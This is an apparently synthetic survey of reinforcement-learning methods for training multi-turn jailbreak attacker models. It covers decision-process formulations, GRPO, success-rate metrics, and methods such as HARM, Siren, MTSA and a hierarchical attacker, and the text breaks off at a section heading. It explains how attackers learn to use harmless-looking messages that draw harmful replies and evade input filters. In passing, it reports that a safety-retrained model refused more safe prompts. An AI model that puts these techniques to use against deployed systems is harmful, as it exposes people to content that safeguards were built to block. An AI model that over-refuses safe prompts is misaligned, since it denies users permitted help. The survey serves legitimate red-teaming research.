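# Training Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attackers with Reinforcement Learning

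## Background: a conversation as a sequence of decisions

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. An attack on a language model consists of messages meant to draw out content the model should refuse, and a successful attack is a jailbreak. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attack over several messages. Since 2022, researchers have used a second language model to do part of the red teaming. They often train that model with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

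The attacker model writes the adversarial side of the conversation, the target model (called the "victim" in many papers) replies, and the judge model scores how harmful and how relevant each reply is. Usually only the attacker is trained. In *PsychJail* (2026), which studies persuasion as a means of attack, the target and judge are frozen, meaning that their parameters don't change during training. A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply, and a trajectory is a complete conversation, which ends when the attack succeeds or reaches the turn limit.

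### Why train an attacker

The older way to red-team a model is to pay people to attack it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described such an effort at Anthropic to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs. They compared four types of model at three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew, while the difficulty stayed roughly the same for the other types. If that pattern holds, human testers will find fewer harmful outputs per hour as models improve.

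Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases. They instead used a "red" language model to generate tests, a target to answer them and a classifier to pick out the harmful answers, and later work kept these three parts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that companies use red teaming to find and fix vulnerabilities before deployment but cannot explore the full range of unusual situations by hand.

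Fixed prompts are cheaper than people, but Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, object that they take a lot of expertise to write and provide limited coverage. A large commercial model instructed to play the attacker can adapt to the conversation, but it is expensive to run and its attacks are hard to reproduce. Park and colleagues therefore argue for a small model that researchers can train once and reuse. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) gives two reasons for choosing reinforcement learning: the method treats the target as a black box, and a trained attacker can produce new tests with few resources.

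The attacker can be trained against a black-box target because the update requires the probability that the attacker assigned to its own words and a score for the target's response, but not the target's parameters or gradients. Researchers can therefore use the same procedure on a model they can reach only through a paid interface.

Human testers are still useful. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with questions written by paid human adversaries, and found that 36% of the human questions were offensive, against at most 19% of those from attackers trained with reinforcement learning. They concluded that the two approaches concentrate on different failures and complement each other. They also noted that if no test elicits harm, this is evidence of low risk only on the kind of input that the attacker generated.

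The findings are meant to inform the target's safety training. Mazeika and colleagues built an automated attack into safety training and reported that the resulting model resisted one well-known attack, GCG, better than models with earlier defences did. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) singles out combining attack and defence in this way as especially valuable for iterative safety training.

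Many earlier automated methods improve a prompt over several rounds but start a new chat each time. In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) point out that these methods miss any weakness that appears only in the course of a dialogue. They add that leaving out the history can also inflate the measured success rate, because the target lacks the context it would need to resist the attack.

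### The decision problem

To train an attacker on conversations, researchers describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The model has a state, an action, a rule for reaching the next state, and a reward. In the notation of Park and colleagues, $x_0$ is the goal (the content the attacker tries to elicit), $x_t$ is the attacker's message at turn $t$, and $y_t$ is the target's reply.

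- The state $s_t$ is the goal plus the conversation so far: $s_1 = (x_0)$ at the start, and $s_t = (x_0, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$ from the second turn on.
- The action is the next message, $x_t$. The attacker draws it from its policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over possible messages given the state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the attacker's parameters, which are what training changes.
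- The transition is the target's reply. Adding $x_t$ and $y_t$ to the old state gives $s_{t+1}$.
- The reward $r_t$ is the judge's score for the reply $y_t$, measured against the original goal $x_0$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A conversation satisfies this almost by definition, because the state contains everything either side has written. The transition is generally random, because a language model samples its reply one token at a time, where tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. Belaire and colleagues write the probability of a reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

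The attacker and the target see different information. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025), the attacker writes private reasoning before each message, and the state includes this reasoning. The target receives only the messages, not the reasoning or the goal. *PsychJail* goes further and divides each action into a reading of the target's condition, a choice of tactic, and a message, and sends the target only the message.

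Designers have the most freedom in choosing the reward. *Value Probes* (2026) uses a judge score between 0 and 1 at every turn. Park and colleagues allow scores from −1 to 1, using negative scores as penalties. Guo and colleagues give a whole conversation a reward of 1 if any reply crosses a harmfulness threshold and 0 otherwise. The judge can also be a fixed rule or a small classifier rather than a language model, as in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026). To test whether a target leaks its hidden instructions, for example, that system looks for a run of eight units of text that also occurs in a reference collection of prompts. This rule is easy to check, but most harmful content can't be identified so simply, and any errors the judge makes then affect the score.

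With these parts in place, the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, and $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ means that it comes from a conversation between this attacker and the target. The conversation has $T$ turns, and $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible conversations, weighted by their probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If a three-turn conversation earns 0, 0 and 1, its return is 1 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.81 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so a lower $\gamma$ favours attackers that succeed early.

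The sum of rewards over turns distinguishes this problem from the single-prompt one. With $T = 1$, the best policy picks the message with the highest expected score. With more turns, a message that receives no reward now may be the right choice if it leads to a state from which later success is likely. *Value Probes* expresses this through the value of a conversation prefix, which is the expected discounted reward from that point onwards.

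The same feature makes the problem hard. Belaire and colleagues list three obstacles: the reward for success may come only at the end of a long conversation, an attack can take many turns, and the possible states and actions are unlimited. Even an attacker that chose among only ten candidate messages per turn would have 100,000 possible five-turn scripts, not counting the target's possible replies. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the search by having the attacker write all its messages in advance, which turns the script into one long action. This kind of attacker is called open-loop, while a closed-loop attacker reads each reply before writing its next message.

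### Group Relative Policy Optimization

There are too many possible conversations to compute the expected return exactly, so training works from samples. The attacker holds some conversations, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the messages in the better ones more probable. To decide which are better, the algorithm compares each score with a baseline, because a score of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard goal and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the return. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation.

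*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, dropped the value model and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and their average score serves as the standard. This suits jailbreak research well, since it is natural to let an attacker try the same goal several times. For attempt $i$ with score $R_i$, the advantage is

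$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group.

If four conversations on one goal score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each conversation's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This gives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 for the success and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. The update raises the probability of the messages in the successful conversation and lowers that of the messages in the other three.

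These numbers assume dividing by the number of attempts when averaging the squares, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some software divides by the number of attempts minus one, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the variety of the rewards, among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is.

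With scores of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share $p$ of attempts that succeed. A success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so a rare success gets a large advantage. One success in eight attempts gets 2.65. With three successes in four attempts, each success gets 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. The attacker then learns nothing from the scores on that goal, however many conversations it held. Standard GRPO also gives every message in a conversation the same advantage, even if some messages contributed more than others.

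Two further mechanisms limit how far the attacker moves. The first, clipping, limits the change from a single batch of conversations, which keeps a lucky score in a small group from changing the attacker drastically in one step. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the updated attacker by the probability under the version that produced the conversations. If the allowed range for this ratio is 0.8 to 1.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the ratio reaches 1.2. For a token with a negative advantage, it stops rewarding decreases once the ratio falls to 0.8.

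The other device is a penalty for differing from a reference model, usually a copy of the attacker from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities to every next token and grows as they differ. Clipping limits each update, but many small updates in one direction can still add up to a large change, which the penalty discourages. Perez and colleagues used such a penalty in 2022 to keep their attacker from collapsing to a single high-scoring output. The penalty also discourages the attacker from trying unfamiliar messages that might work. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to do mathematics with tools, leaves the penalty out because it restricts exploration in this way.

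### Measuring success

HarmBench is the most used set of test goals in this field. It contains 510 harmful behaviours that Mazeika et al. designed to violate laws or norms, 400 of which are text-only. Studies of multi-turn attackers tend to use its "standard" part, which needs no document or image. Guo et al. and Park et al. test on all 200 of these goals, and Feng et al. test on 159.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of test goals for which the judge counts an attack as successful. ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal. ASR@3 allows three and counts the goal as broken if at least one of them works. For a set of goals $\mathcal{X}$ and $k$ attempts,

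$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \max_{1 \le i \le k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{attempt } i \text{ on goal } x \text{ succeeds}\right]$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of goals and the bracketed term is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Extra attempts raise the reported success rate quickly. If one attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.936. Allowing three attempts could thus raise the reported success rate of an attacker with an ASR@1 of 60% to about 94%, without any change to the attacker.

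That calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard. At the other extreme, if an attacker always succeeded on 60% of the goals and never on the rest, its ASR@3 would still be 60%. Real results lie in between. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues report an ASR@1 of 79.8% and an ASR@5 of 96.8% on HarmBench, which means about five of the 159 goals remained without a success after five attempts. With equal and independent chances, ASR@5 would have been 99.97%, leaving practically none.

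Allowing many attempts can hide large differences between attackers. In the same tests, Jailbreak-R1, which sends a single prompt per attempt, had an attack success rate of 15.1% with one attempt (ASR@1) and 93.5% with fifty.

The success rate of a multi-turn attack also depends on which replies count. Park and colleagues' main measure allows three conversations of up to five turns each and counts a success at any turn, so the attacker has up to fifteen chances. By this measure, one version of their attacker scores 99.5% on HarmBench against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It scores 73.2% with one conversation per goal and only the last reply counted. Comparing one paper's ASR@3 with another's ASR@1 is therefore a poor way to judge which attacker is better.

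Small gaps may be due to chance even when the measures match. With 200 goals, each goal changes the score by half a percentage point. If we treat the goals as a random sample, an ASR@1 of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

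## 2022 to mid-2025: from single prompts to training turn by turn

### Attackers that send one prompt

The first attackers trained with reinforcement learning sent a single message per attempt. In 2022 Perez and colleagues trained one against Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier estimated the probability $p$ that the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the attacker's reward was $-\log(1-p)$. The reward is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, 2.30 when it is 0.9 and 4.61 when it is 0.99, so it kept rising as the classifier became more certain, even when the reply already counted as offensive.

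Before any training, the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40% when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weakest, but 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found one type of question that worked and kept asking it. The reward did not discourage this, because repeating a successful question earned as much as asking a different successful one. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as difficult for the chatbot as those written by paid human adversaries.

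One remedy is to reward variety directly. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* the attacker earned more when the prompts in a batch differed from one another, and when the researchers removed this term, it collapsed onto a very narrow range of prompts. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, compared each new prompt with all the prompts the attacker had written so far in training. Their objective is

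$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the toxicity of the target's reply $y$, and the second term is the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The third term favours prompts $x$ that the attacker itself considers unlikely, given its instructions $z$, and so keeps its choices random. The $B_i$ are two novelty rewards. One falls as a prompt shares more phrases with earlier prompts, and the other falls as its meaning comes closer to theirs. The weights $\beta$, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each term counts.

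Suppose a familiar prompt earns 0.9 for toxicity and loses 0.5 for its similarity to earlier prompts, while an unfamiliar one earns 0.6 and loses 0.1. The unfamiliar prompt gets the higher total reward, 0.5 compared with 0.4. If the attacker keeps repeating it, the similarity penalty grows, which gives the attacker a reason to try different prompts.

Hong and colleagues tested this with a small, 137-million-parameter attacker. When the target had to continue film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew toxic text about as often as attackers trained without the novelty rewards, and its prompts were much more varied. When the target followed instructions, the curiosity-driven attacker drew toxic text more often and its prompts were again more varied. The researchers infer that exploration helps an attacker find more effective prompts. A hate-speech classifier scored the text, so the finding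 concerns offensive language and may not carry over to the harmful tasks in HarmBench. Later conversational attackers also lost variety.

*RL-MTJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that single-prompt attackers such as curiosity-driven red teaming and Jailbreak-R1 (2025) have to put the whole malicious intent into one message, whereas real users come back and try again. Perez and colleagues already had evidence in 2022 that the later turns matter. They instructed a model, without reinforcement learning, to provoke a chatbot over dialogues of up to eight turns, and offensive replies tended to become more frequent as the dialogue went on.

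### Keeping the best message at each turn

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained HARM, one of the first conversational attackers. Every conversation starts with a question from a bank of about 128,000, which they generated from a list of 2,255 specific risks. HARM then writes the attacking side's later turns. The fixed openings spread the tests over many kinds of harm, and the researchers expected them to make collapse less likely.

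The attacker learns by rejection sampling, also called best-of-N sampling. At each turn it writes several candidate messages, the target answers each one, and a reward model scores how unsafe each answer is. The researchers keep only the message that drew the least safe answer, then fine-tune the attacker to give the kept messages a higher probability. If four candidates draw answers scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, only the second candidate enters the training data, and the size of its lead does not affect the training.

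Zhang and colleagues chose rejection sampling because it let them collect the conversations first and train afterwards. PPO needs fresh conversations throughout training, which they judged too slow with several turns.

They measured success by the flipping rate, the share of conversations in which the safety score drops by at least a threshold $\tau$ from one reply to the next. They tried the method on three targets that had resisted an earlier version of the attacker, which only imitated human red-teamers. Rejection sampling raised the flipping rate on all three, most on the targets that had flipped least often before, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. On a hundred test questions against that target, GPT-3.5-turbo instructed to attack did better than the imitator but worse than the attacker trained by rejection sampling.

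However, the flipping rate favours attacks that succeed suddenly over those that wear a target down gradually. If the safety score falls from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0 over five replies, the target has lost all its resistance, but no single drop exceeds 2. With a threshold of 6, this conversation doesn't count as a flip.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make one target, Zephyr-7B-beta, safer. They took 3,808 questions from the bank that had drawn unsafe answers, paired those answers with safer ones, and added the pairs to about 62,000 examples from the model's original preference training. The retrained model flipped much less often over five turns, even though the added examples were all single-turn. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that can look unsafe, rose from 2.8% to 16.0%.

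### Learning from pairs of messages

Rejection sampling makes no use of the losing messages. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs consisting of a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$, both written for the same conversation so far, $s$. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid s)}\right)$$

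where $\pi_\theta$ is the attacker in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a message has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to these changes.

At the start both fractions are 1, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. The expression in brackets is then $\log 2 - \log 0.5 = \log 4$, $\sigma$ of this is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The formula uses only the ranking of the two messages. It doesn't specify how to decide which one won, and researchers have done this in quite different ways.

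In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) started from scripts that break a harmful question into three or four messages. They sent these to GPT-4o one at a time and had a language model label each reply as harmful or harmless. Whenever a reply was labeled harmful, they kept all the messages up to that point, including those that had drawn harmless replies. They first trained the attacker to imitate the kept messages, then trained it with DPO, using messages from a weaker model, Baichuan-13B, as the rejected examples.

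Both stages contributed. On 50 goals, with Mistral-7B as attacker and a second copy of it as target, the full procedure reached an attack success rate of 86%, compared with 68% for imitation alone and 52% for DPO alone. In the main experiments, the best attackers reached 90% against Gemini-1.5-Pro and 70% against GPT-4o, but only 32% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. These tests also used 50 goals, so the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

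In these tests, Zhao and Zhang showed GPT-4 the target's reply without the attacker's goal and asked whether it contained anything potentially harmful. This standard was lenient because a reply could count as a success without fulfilling that goal.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if GPT-4o gave the reply the highest of five harm scores. They also trained the target along with the attacker. The two models hold conversations of up to five turns, both learn from the results, and the cycle repeats with the updated models. On 200 goals from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, the attacker's average success rate against six targets rose over three cycles from 58.1% to 61.1% and then 63.9%.

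Most of that gain came from a few targets. The rate rose from 51.0% to 64.0% against Vicuna-7B, but only from 65.0% to 66.5% against GPT-4o, a difference of three goals. The starting rates already include one cycle of preference training, so they don't show how much DPO added to the attacker's initial imitation stage.

### The charge of short-sightedness

Suppose an attacker can open a conversation in two ways. Opening A draws a reply that scores 0.4 but makes the target more likely to refuse later, and the final reply scores 0. Opening B draws a reply that scores 0.1 but leads to a final reply that scores 0.9. An attacker that ranks messages by the immediate reply picks A. Adding up the rewards favours B by 1.0 to 0.4, and counting only the final reply favours it by 0.9 to 0. If the final reward is discounted by a factor $\gamma$, B is still better whenever $0.1+0.9\gamma > 0.4$, which means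 $\gamma > 1/3$.

Xiong and colleagues say that HARM, Siren and MTSA all sample several messages at a turn, rank them by the harmfulness of the replies, and train on the top-ranked ones. Xiong and colleagues call this "myopic" and give an example of a conversation in which an early message scores poorly but is essential to the later success.

The account fits HARM. Zhang and colleagues write that they "greedily" record the message with the worst immediate reply. Since HARM's first message comes from the question bank, the attacker could make this mistake only from its second message on. A practical reason to be greedy is that it requires fewer replies from the target. With four candidates at each of five turns, ranking by the next reply takes 4 × 5 = 20 replies, while playing every candidate through to the fifth turn takes 4 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 60.

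In Siren, Zhao and Zhang kept harmless-looking messages if a later reply was harmful, rather than ranking candidates by their replies. If a score of 0.9 counts as harmful and 0.4 doesn't, opening B enters Siren's training data and opening A is left out. A fairer objection is that Siren never checks whether the losing message, which comes from a weaker model, would have failed, so the attacker may learn to avoid that model's style rather than its mistakes.

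Descriptions of MTSA contradict each other. Xiong and colleagues say it maximizes the harmfulness of the immediate reply. Park and colleagues list its signal as preferences plus a "future-reward" in a table of methods for training attackers, and call the result indirect future-aware credit. But in their text, they say the future reward serves to align the target.

The method section of *MTSA* settles the question. The loss that contains the future reward trains the target. At some turn the target has two possible replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same conversation $s$. Guo and colleagues continue the conversation from each reply to the end and score the two endings, $R$ and $R'$, for safety and helpfulness. The target then minimizes

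$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid s)}\right]-\left[R-R'\right]\right)^2$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the target before and after the update, and $\eta$ controls how far one update may move it. Unlike DPO, this loss depends on the size of the gap between the endings. If the endings score 0.9 and 0.2 and $\eta$ is 1, the loss reaches zero when the odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ have grown by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, or about 2.

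Guo and colleagues found that the loss gave the target a better combination of safety and helpfulness than supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a related preference method. After three cycles, the attacker's success rate against Zephyr-7B-beta had fallen from 74.5% to 23.5%. The success rates of two multi-turn attacks not used in training also fell, one from 43.5% to 12.5% and the other from 57.5% to 19.5%.

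The researchers estimate that the extra conversations raise the total number of tokens from 1,792, when training on the last turn alone, to 2,158, an increase of about 20%. They report 16.96%, which is the increase as a share of the new total.

MTSA's attacker trains with ordinary DPO, without the future-reward loss, but Guo and colleagues state that they choose its winning and losing messages by the rewards of the ending states. They use the immediate reply to help pick out turns where the attack did poorly, then sample alternative messages at those turns and continue the conversation to its end. Between openings A and B, the attacker would therefore learn to prefer B.

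Xiong and colleagues are therefore wrong about what MTSA's attacker maximizes, though they are right that each training pair concerns a single turn. Park and colleagues correctly say in their text that the future-reward loss trains the target, but their table is misleading on this point. "Indirect future-aware credit" is still a reasonable description of the attacker's preference pairs.

Judging a message by how the conversation ends can be misleading, because the ending also depends on luck. Suppose that conversations succeed 60% of the time after message B and 30% of the time after message A, and that researchers run one conversation from each. B succeeds and A fails with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, the reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the rest are ties. Of the pairs with a clear winner, 0.12 / 0.54, or 22%, would train the attacker to prefer the worse message. Running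 more conversations from each message would reduce these errors but take more computation.

An attacker trained on how conversations end also doesn't necessarily plan far ahead. In a test of up to eight turns, the average harm score of MTSA's attacker peaked at 3.49 out of 5 on turn three and fell to 2.15 by turn eight. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to an attack strategy that depends on success in the first few turns and a model that can't plan efficiently over so many. They didn't train a version of the attacker on pairs ranked by the immediate reply, so their experiments don't show how much ranking by the ending helped. Xiong and colleagues made the first measured comparison with conversation-level training in December 2025.

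## August to October 2025: learning from whole conversations

HARM, Siren and MTSA learned from messages that researchers had first sorted into better and worse. In the second half of 2025, two groups had the attacker hold new conversations throughout training and updated it using the rewards from those conversations.

In August, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, gave the attacker a value function, a model that estimates how much reward the rest of a conversation will bring. They later revised the paper under the title *There are Levels to It*. In October, Guo and colleagues introduced DialTree, which does without a value function and instead compares many continuations of the same conversation. (This group, at Georgia Tech and Oracle, is not the one behind MTSA, whose first author is also called Guo.)

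The two papers claim different firsts. The August 2025 version of the first paper claims the first formulation of multi-turn red teaming as a Markov decision process, the first value-based sequential decision-making in adversarial prompting, and the "first principled application" of hierarchical reinforcement learning to red teaming. DialTree claims more narrowly to be the first to extend GRPO to multi-turn red-teaming dialogues with "non-verifiable" rewards, meaning rewards that come from an imperfect judge rather than a check against a known answer. Guo and colleagues also mention a defence paper from earlier in 2025 that had already treated multi-turn jailbreaking as a series of decisions, without training an attacker, which weakens the first paper's claim about the formulation, at least in its broad form. Neither paper could claim the first trained conversational attacker, since HARM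 dates from 2024.

### Choosing an approach, then writing the message

Belaire and colleagues split the attacker into two policies. At each turn, the high-level policy reads the goal and the conversation so far, then picks a guide, a short instruction that sets the approach for the next message. In the main version, it picks from ten templates, eight of which assign a persona, and a program fills in the topic. The low-level policy reads the conversation and the guide, but not the goal, and writes the message token by token.

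The split is meant to make it much easier to work out which decisions led to a success at the end of a conversation. If each message has 100 tokens, a ten-turn conversation contains 1,000 decisions about tokens but only ten about guides. This arrangement, in which one policy sets short-term aims for another, is called hierarchical reinforcement learning. Researchers in other fields had long used it where rewards are rare.

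The reward at each turn is the harm score of the target's reply minus the harm score of the attacker's own message, $R(y_t) - R(x_t)$. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, supplies both scores and takes the conversation so far into account. (The paper at one point defines $R$ as the probability of the label "safe", which would turn the aim upside down. Everywhere else it treats $R$ as a measure of harm.) Four made-up cases show what the subtraction does:

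| Harm score of message | Harm score of reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The attacker earns the highest reward for messages that look harmless but draw harmful replies. Belaire and colleagues wanted this partly because such messages are harder for a filter on the target's input to detect. A blunt request that the target refuses brings a large penalty, which encourages the attacker to wait before asking directly.

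The table also shows that a successful blunt request gets no more reward than small talk. Training therefore gives the attacker little incentive to test whether the target complies when simply asked, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a full list of the target's weaknesses. The reward formula doesn't include the goal. The high-level policy is given the goal, but the reward as written goes to any harmful reply, including one on another subject.

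### Estimating what the conversation is still worth

To look beyond the next reply, the high-level policy relies on a critic, which is the usual name for a learned value function. For a conversation $s_t$ and a guide $g_t$, the critic estimates

$$Q(s_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_t) - R(x_t) + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the conversation after the target has replied, averaged over the guides that the policy might choose next. The critic also receives the goal, which the formula leaves out for brevity.

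In the earlier example of openings A and B, the critic would learn that A does not lead to a more harmful reply and that B leads to a reply worth 0.9. The policy would then become more likely to choose B, even though the first reply to B is less harmful than the first reply to A.

The critic learns from one turn at a time. After the target replies, the training procedure adds the observed reward to the critic's estimate for the new state, then adjusts the critic's estimate for the previous state towards that sum. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Over many updates, it spreads both the effect of a late success and any errors in the estimates backwards through the conversation. After a late success, the estimate for the second-to-last state rises first, then the estimate for the state before it.

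During training, the low-level policy also writes several candidate messages at each turn. The procedure usually sends the one the critic rates highest, and otherwise sends one at random. HARM had to send every candidate to the target to find the best one. In the earlier example of four candidates at each of five turns, ranking them with a critic cuts the number of target replies from 20 to five. This is useful only if the critic ranks candidates accurately, which it won't do early in training.

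### Credit for single tokens

The low-level policy needs to know which words in a message helped. Its score for a whole message is

$$\mathcal{G} = R(y_t) - R(x_t) + J(g_t, x_t)$$

where $J$ measures how close the message is in meaning to the guide. Without this term, the low-level policy could ignore the guide and settle on one message that happened to work well by itself.

Belaire and colleagues estimate a token's contribution by blanking it out, recomputing the score and subtracting the new score from the original. Suppose the reply scores 0.8, the message 0.3 and the similarity 0.5, so that $\mathcal{G} = 1.0$. If blanking out a token lowers the message's harm score to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the new score is 1.2 and the token's contribution is −0.2, so the policy becomes less likely to use that token in a similar place. If blanking out another token lowers the reply's score to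 0.6 and the similarity to 0.4, the new score is 0.7 and the contribution is +0.3.

In the second case, as the equations read, Llama Guard rates the target's original reply again, this time as an answer to the message with a token blanked out. The method therefore measures how much a token affects Llama Guard's rating, which can differ from how much it affected the target. A phrase that persuaded the target to comply but makes no difference to how harmful the answer looks would get little credit. Asking the target again for every blanked-out token would measure the effect on the target, but a message of 100 tokens would then take 100 extra replies.

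Blanking out tokens one at a time also misses their combined effects. Suppose a message scores 0.7, still scores 0.7 when either of two tokens is blanked out, and scores 0.1 when both are. Each token appears to contribute nothing when tested alone. Belaire and colleagues therefore blank out pairs as well and average the results. Considering only these two tokens, each gets $(0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3$.

A message of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, so the method considers only the few tokens that receive the most attention from Llama Guard. Ten tokens give 10 single gaps and 45 pairs to score. The researchers say the effect on running time is negligible, because the classifier produces only one output for each altered message, whereas the other models write whole texts.

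### Results of the hierarchical attacker

Belaire and colleagues tested conversations of up to 30 turns. Their metric, ASR@30, is the share of goals for which at least one of the first 30 replies was harmful. The 30 refers to turns in a conversation, not separate attempts. They ran each attack in a "myopic" setting, where the target receives only the latest message, and a "context-aware" setting, where it receives the whole conversation, as a real chatbot does.

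On HarmBench goals, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, the hierarchical attacker reached 99.9% in the myopic setting and 97.0% in the context-aware one. Every older method tested also did worse over 30 turns when the target could see the history, some much worse. PAIR, in which an untrained language model keeps revising a prompt, fell from 93.0% to 52.5%. Over only five turns, WildTeaming, which combines tactics collected from real users, fell from 65.0% to 10.3%, while the hierarchical attacker fell from 75.2% to 62.5%. Some of this gap may come from how the older methods were adapted, because most were not built for conversations and the researchers had to add the history to their prompts.

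The revised paper adds comparisons with two stronger methods. In the same 30-turn test, MTSA's attacker reached 87.0%, and X-Teaming, a team of untrained language models that plan and write attacks together, reached 86.1%. The hierarchical attacker's lead over the best earlier multi-turn methods is thus about ten points on this target, far less than its lead over HARM, which scored 22.0%. On goals from WildBench, a collection of tasks from real users, WildTeaming scored 77.5%, slightly above the 76.0% of the hierarchical attacker's best version.

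One ablation replaces every guide with a blank. HarmBench success against the same target then falls from 97.0% to 35.0%, and across all targets and sets of goals the relative drop ranges from 58% to 79%. Belaire and colleagues read this as evidence for the hierarchy, but a blank guide removes both the learned choice among approaches and the hand-written approaches themselves. Testing an attacker that picks guides at random would separate the two effects. If it did nearly as well as the trained attacker, most of the benefit would come from the hand-written approaches.

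There is some evidence that the choice matters. In the revised paper, the researchers counted how often each template followed each other one. The policy tends to open with one of the generic templates and then use many different personas, in no fixed order, though this variety doesn't necessarily mean the sequence is well planned. The researchers also varied the number of templates and found that having more helped only a little.

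In another ablation, the researchers tried three other ways of assigning token rewards: dividing the message's reward equally among its tokens, giving later tokens progressively larger shares, and blanking out single tokens but not pairs. The full method earned the highest reward in training. This supports scoring tokens by their content rather than their position, though the researchers compared training curves, not success rates on new goals.

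### DialTree: many continuations of one conversation

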